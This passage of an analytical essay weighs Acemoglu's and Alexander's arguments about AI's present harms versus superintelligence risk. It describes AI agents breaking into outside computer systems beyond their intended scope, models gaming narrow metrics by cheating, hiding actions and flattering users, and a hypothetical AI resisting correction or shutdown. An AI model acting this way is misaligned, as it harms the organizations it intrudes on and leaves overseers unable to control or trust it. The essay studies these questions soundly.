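Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms with records going back to 2018, young workers in the most exposed jobs are about 18 percentage points behind. Controlling for how many workers in each occupation went to college halves the gap to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results are hard to interpret. A weak market for graduates might explain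 part of the gap, but AI might also be hurting graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case controlling for education would hide some of AI's effect.

Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022, and its later growth continued long after interest rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research, the same economists say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is responsible. They also say the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

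Other research has produced mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that, like theirs, found no widespread fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI. In American data through 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Government records show patterns by age and industry similar to those in the ADP data. Research on college-educated workers in California, however, suggests that layoffs may have risen in exposed jobs there.

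AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start their careers, though nobody has measured the effect well. The evidence for this is stronger than what Acemoglu had in 2021, and the harm resembles the one he described. But the gap opened after ChatGPT appeared, so it isn't evidence that AI was already damaging the labor market when he wrote.

### Acemoglu's forecast

Acemoglu himself expects the effect on jobs to stay limited. In May 2026, according to the news site Digital Today, he said that studies had not yet shown a clear impact on employment rates or layoffs. The following month he told Fortune's business editor that only about 5 percent of tasks would be profitable to automate in the near term (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He put the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount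 of labor and capital, at roughly 0.55 percent over a decade.

These forecasts depend on the same view of technology as the "double whammy", though Acemoglu now adds that the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a modest gain. In 2021 he concluded that mediocre AI was especially bad for workers, and in 2026 he argues that AI's limits mean it will take over only a small number of tasks. The two claims are compatible, but together they make the effect on jobs look less ominous than the op-ed did.

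Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI, and that AGI is therefore "not just a theoretical issue". He doubted that it was near, because current models still failed at too many parts of real work. Anyone who expects those failures to disappear soon should expect far more automation than he does. He also warned that there might be a revolution if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find work.

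The estimate may be too low. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs* (2024) records that Acemoglu was already using the 5 percent figure in October 2024, when it referred to the share of jobs that AI would heavily affect within ten years. AI has improved a lot since then. By August 2026 he was praising its progress in mathematical proofs, and Fortune reported that he thought future job losses should be a concern.

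### Surveillance, bias and public debate

The surveillance of Uyghurs was the best-established harm in the op-ed, and the one Alexander did not dispute. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, and that its detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. The office also described extensive electronic surveillance, including cameras with facial recognition. It is less certain how much worse AI made the repression, since the police also relied on checkpoints, informers and home visits.

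There was also evidence on bias and public debate, which Alexander's post left aside. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness. The disparity was real, but it doesn't by itself establish Acemoglu's further claim that algorithms sometimes intensify existing bias. To establish that, researchers have to compare the algorithm's decisions with those judges would make without it.

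The evidence that ranking algorithms damage democracy is weaker. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Three months is a short time, though, and the experiment could not show what politics would be like if the platforms had never ranked posts for anyone.

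## Is superintelligence a different kind of problem from misuse?

Acemoglu blamed the harms of AI on how people were using and developing it. Alexander thought this made narrow AI much like earlier technologies. He argued that superintelligence would be an exception because it could do harm that no human intended.

### The electricity argument

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that any general-purpose technology makes many activities more efficient, including some evil ones. Electricity, for example, powers surveillance cameras, made the electric chair possible, and put hand weavers out of work. He concluded that every charge in articles like Acemoglu's applies equally to some older technology. Hardly anyone regrets electricity, so such charges can't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

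Claims about AI's present harms may still be true, and those harms may still call for regulation. When faulty wiring burned down houses, governments wrote safety codes, and the fact that candles also burned down houses would not have been a good reason to do nothing. Alexander partly accepted this, suggesting as a compromise that people expect bad side effects from any new technology and look for ways to avert them. He noted that governments oversaw electricity a little and nuclear power a good deal more, but he had no general answer as to which one narrow AI resembles.

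Acemoglu drew a more pessimistic lesson from the weavers, and saw AI's resemblance to earlier machines as a reason to worry. According to Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks* (2021), he began a December 2021 webcast with the Luddites, textile workers who protested when British factory owners replaced skilled weavers with machines. The government did nothing to help them. Workers eventually came to terms with automation, partly because higher productivity lowered prices, but that was little comfort to the people who lost their trade.

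The comparison with electricity also leaves out differences of degree. A police force with ordinary cameras has to pay people to watch the screens, which limits how many citizens it can follow. Facial recognition software removes much of that limit. In this way, AI could make an old abuse far worse while still being a tool that people control.

Alexander also asked who would do the overseeing. He thought more regulation might be justified in countries where "the good people are overseeing the bad people rather than vice versa", and he joked that few such countries existed. Acemoglu didn't answer this in the op-ed, but he gave a partial answer in October 2026, in a series of questions about AI on Twitter. If AI is going to shape a democratic society's future, he wrote, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He rejected the idea that citizens could leave the matter to experts,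 or to companies kept in check by competition.

The economist Joshua Gans replied to each of the posts and collected the results in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He pointed out that people in AI laboratories already choose the objectives of every machine-learning system. A government that declines to oversee AI therefore leaves that choice to the laboratories. This is a good reply to Alexander where democracy works, but government oversight wouldn't help the Uyghurs, because their own government runs the surveillance.

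### A new kind of actor

Alexander wrote that people misusing technology is "as old as dirt", whereas "technology misusing itself is a novel problem". Swoboda and colleagues similarly distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or cause an accident with it, for example when a small group uses it to help make a biological weapon. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

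The argument for taking misaligned goals seriously starts from the premise that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Whatever goal an AI system ends up with, it will probably do better if it stays switched on and acquires more resources. If it can also improve its own design, its abilities may soon exceed those of the people in charge. If they then notice that its goal is wrong and try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist, because the change would stop it from achieving its original goal. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might succeed.

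In the superintelligence scenario, harm doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, and the AI itself may try to stop people from shutting it down. An electric fence, even when misused, never does this. This difference in kind supports Alexander's view that some people may reasonably study superintelligence as a separate problem, but it doesn't establish how probable the danger is. Each step in the scenario could fail, and the step from self-improvement to overwhelming ability is especially speculative.

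Some critics reject the idea that AI is an actor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but "normal", and object to treating it as something like a separate species. In *AI as Social Technology*, also from the Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own goals to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its survival a scandal. An idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more serious doubt, because if AI remains a tool, the electricity argument applies to all of AI and Alexander's exception never arises.

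### What "true reasoning" has to do with it

The op-ed's only premise about AI's abilities was that they did not involve "anything close to true reasoning". If this was correct in 2021, it was a reason to think that superintelligence was not about to arrive. But it was not evidence about how a superintelligence would behave once someone built one, just as knowing that an asteroid is forty years away doesn't show that it will miss. To show that there was nothing to fear, Acemoglu needed a much stronger premise, such as that machines can never reason or that a machine without true reasoning can't do great harm, but he argued for neither.

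Timing matters when people set priorities, since early work on a distant technology may be wasted. But claims about timing go out of date. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer since the 1930s. Mukunda (2026) recalled in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that only three years earlier, the company had been announcing that its models were good at grade-school math.

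Acemoglu has changed his assessment too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reported in August that Acemoglu saw genuine advances in comprehension, coding and scientific discovery. He also stressed that models are exceptional at some tasks and unreliable at others, so users have to do "a lot of detailed babysitting". He can consistently think that today's models fall well short of AGI, but he can no longer base that view on their lacking anything like reasoning.

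The computer scientist Cal Newport defends a newer version of the premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He wrote that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, that they are many technical innovations away if they are possible at all, and that larger language models won't be enough. He dismissed the expectation that models will design better versions of themselves as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Newport claimed only that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, so his argument doesn't rule out the danger.

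### Human failings

A better case against separate work on superintelligence grants that AI might threaten humanity and locates the cause in people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. It has four premises:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty is also present.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
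4. If they can reduce the risk this way, and have reason to do so anyway, they have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which AI takes over.

Frailty here covers ignorance, recklessness and selfishness, in institutions as well as individuals. It can affect how people design, use and regulate AI. The argument would supply a reason, missing from Acemoglu's op-ed, why work on ordinary misuse might also deal with superintelligence.

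Swoboda and colleagues doubted the first premise. Several researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. AI systems may also do some of the research themselves. A defender can reply that poor coordination and careless delegation are human failings too, but by that standard every harm from technology is a human failing, which makes the premise true but uninformative. A bridge collapse would also count as a human failing, but engineers would still have to study metal fatigue to prevent one.

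The fourth premise has a related weakness. People may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings could lead to one and need correcting. Swoboda and colleagues added that humanity might get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence, and that some failings may be impossible to overcome. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

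They accepted that better human conduct would reduce many serious risks from AI. Steven Pinker offered the simplest remedy of this kind for a doomsday computer, "don't build one". This is sound advice that depends entirely on human choices, but people who have stopped worrying about superintelligence have no reason to follow it.

### How present harms could add up

Present harms might also contribute to an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already in use could make other catastrophes more likely or leave people less able to respond to them. The philosopher Toby Ord calls anything with this effect an existential risk factor. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push governments toward weapons that would.

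Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described how AI might work in the same way. Two governments that each fear the other's lead in AI may neglect safety and stop cooperating on other dangers. Their rivalry could also raise the chance of armed conflict. All of this could happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any system escaping control. Other researchers call such dangers structural because they arise when a technology changes the conditions in which people act. Alexander's contrast between people misusing technology and technology misusing itself leaves out these structural dangers.

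Whether surveillance counts as an existential risk depends on the definition. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, so a permanent police state would not count. Under Ord's broader definition, a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance, the harm on Acemoglu's list that worried Alexander most, would then belong to the debates about both present harms and existential risk.

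Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented all this as a hypothesis. They didn't estimate how much AI adds to the total risk, and they deliberately said little about how AI might reduce other dangers. Still, if they are even partly right, someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival has reason to care about surveillance and public debate now.

### Acemoglu on "distorted intelligence"

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside organizations' computer systems while pursuing goals that people had set for them. Acemoglu gave his explanation in late September in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). Social Europe published the essay a week later as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026).

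Acemoglu blamed the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from users' approval, the share of tasks completed or a standard test, none of which fully captures what people want. A model can therefore improve its score by cheating, hiding what it has done or flattering the user. Acemoglu compared this with social media, where companies pursued growth and a few narrow measures and did great harm to society.

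Companies train one large model for coding, then for law, then for advanced mathematics, adjusting the whole model each time. More speculatively, Acemoglu suspected that each round might add an ability while distorting the model's behavior elsewhere, though he admitted that nobody could be sure. He called the result distorted intelligence and compared it to a house of cards. In the Norwegian translation, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), he thought AI might be more like a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work, and he rejected the image of a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel.

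There is much stronger evidence for the problem of narrow metrics than for the house of cards. Anthropic attributed its own breaches to "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the OpenAI case, the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the break-in was outside their intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but that it very rarely limited what they did.

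The car analogy doesn't fit that record well, since a car with broken brakes doesn't register a red light and decide to drive on because other cars are doing it. The agents behaved more like Alexander's new class of actor, with ethics that people only partly control. But in the passage Acemoglu quoted, the agents were trying to finish a job and showed no sign of seeking power or their own survival. The passage is much stronger evidence of misalignment than of a likely takeover.

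Acemoglu proposed simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He thought it more realistic to build specialized applications that use only some of a large model's abilities. One problem with this approach is that the agents in the break-ins already had an intended scope and went beyond it. A separate model that had never learned the dangerous skills would be safer but less useful.

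Gans also disliked the remedy because he thought restrictions on AI would discourage experiments and leave discovery to a few organizations. He thought people could learn to manage AI's distortions after the fact, as they do with distortions from other people. He acknowledged a bias, because strict rules would probably have blocked his own AI start-up. Learning from mistakes works well when people can recover from them, but it is a poor plan for a danger that allows only one attempt.

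Gans accepted much of Acemoglu's diagnosis but denied that it was an alternative to worrying about superintelligence. He wrote that an AI can be "super AND distorted", which is the traditional concern of people who work on AI safety. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine becomes powerful enough, it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, even though harming them is not its goal. The danger comes from combining a badly chosen goal with great ability, and Acemoglu had described the badly chosen goal.

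Acemoglu would probably reply that the ability doesn't exist. In his Twitter post, he objected that people confuse goal-driven, autonomous behavior with intelligence, when plants and insects also pursue goals. But a swarm of locusts can ruin a harvest without being intelligent in his sense. Safety depends on how much a system can do in pursuit of its goal, whether or not people call it intelligent.

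Acemoglu also wrote that he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". People who worry about misalignment doubt that anyone knows how to train and monitor a far more capable system well enough, so with this condition he assumes a solution to the problem they are trying to solve.

Even so, the essay differs greatly from the op-ed, which had told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence. As recently as July 2026, Acemoglu had called extreme fear of AI misplaced, in an essay that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). In the autumn he distinguished societal alignment, which concerns whose interests AI serves, from preventing "superintelligent rogue AI", which he now thought deserved its own response. He called the second challenge the "more urgent" one and wrote that "both certainly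 matter".

### Does work on weak systems help with strong ones?

Alexander called controlling weak AI important in itself and a trial run for controlling stronger systems. His main evidence of cooperation was the Asilomar Conference, which the Future of Life Institute held in California in January 2017. The resulting principles cover both concerns. One is that any AI system involved in judicial decisions should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, and another is that people should plan against catastrophic and existential risks. But signing a list of principles is easy, and it doesn't show that the same research will serve both aims.

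His example of such research was interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their results. The present-day use he had in mind was parole algorithms, which are a weak example. Outsiders can't inspect the formula behind COMPAS, the program ProPublica examined, because the company treats it as a trade secret. A court or legislature could change that without any new science. Large language models are a better example, because even the company that built one can't simply read its billions of numerical settings to learn how it reached a result.

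The 2026 incidents are a better test, and they support part of Alexander's claim. They gave researchers real cases of misaligned behavior in systems well short of superintelligence. Investigators learned from the agents' reasoning that they had understood the limits they broke. This matters for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions can help an agent that doesn't know the rules, but one that knows them and breaks them anyway needs different training or firmer restraints.

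But the agents had written down their reasons plainly. Alexander's harder case was an AGI that conceals its real goals, and studying openly stated reasoning does little to prepare researchers for that. Being able to read the record also didn't prevent the break-ins. To show that work on weak systems carries over to stronger ones, researchers would need a safeguard that stops today's agents and still works on more capable ones that have reason to get around it.
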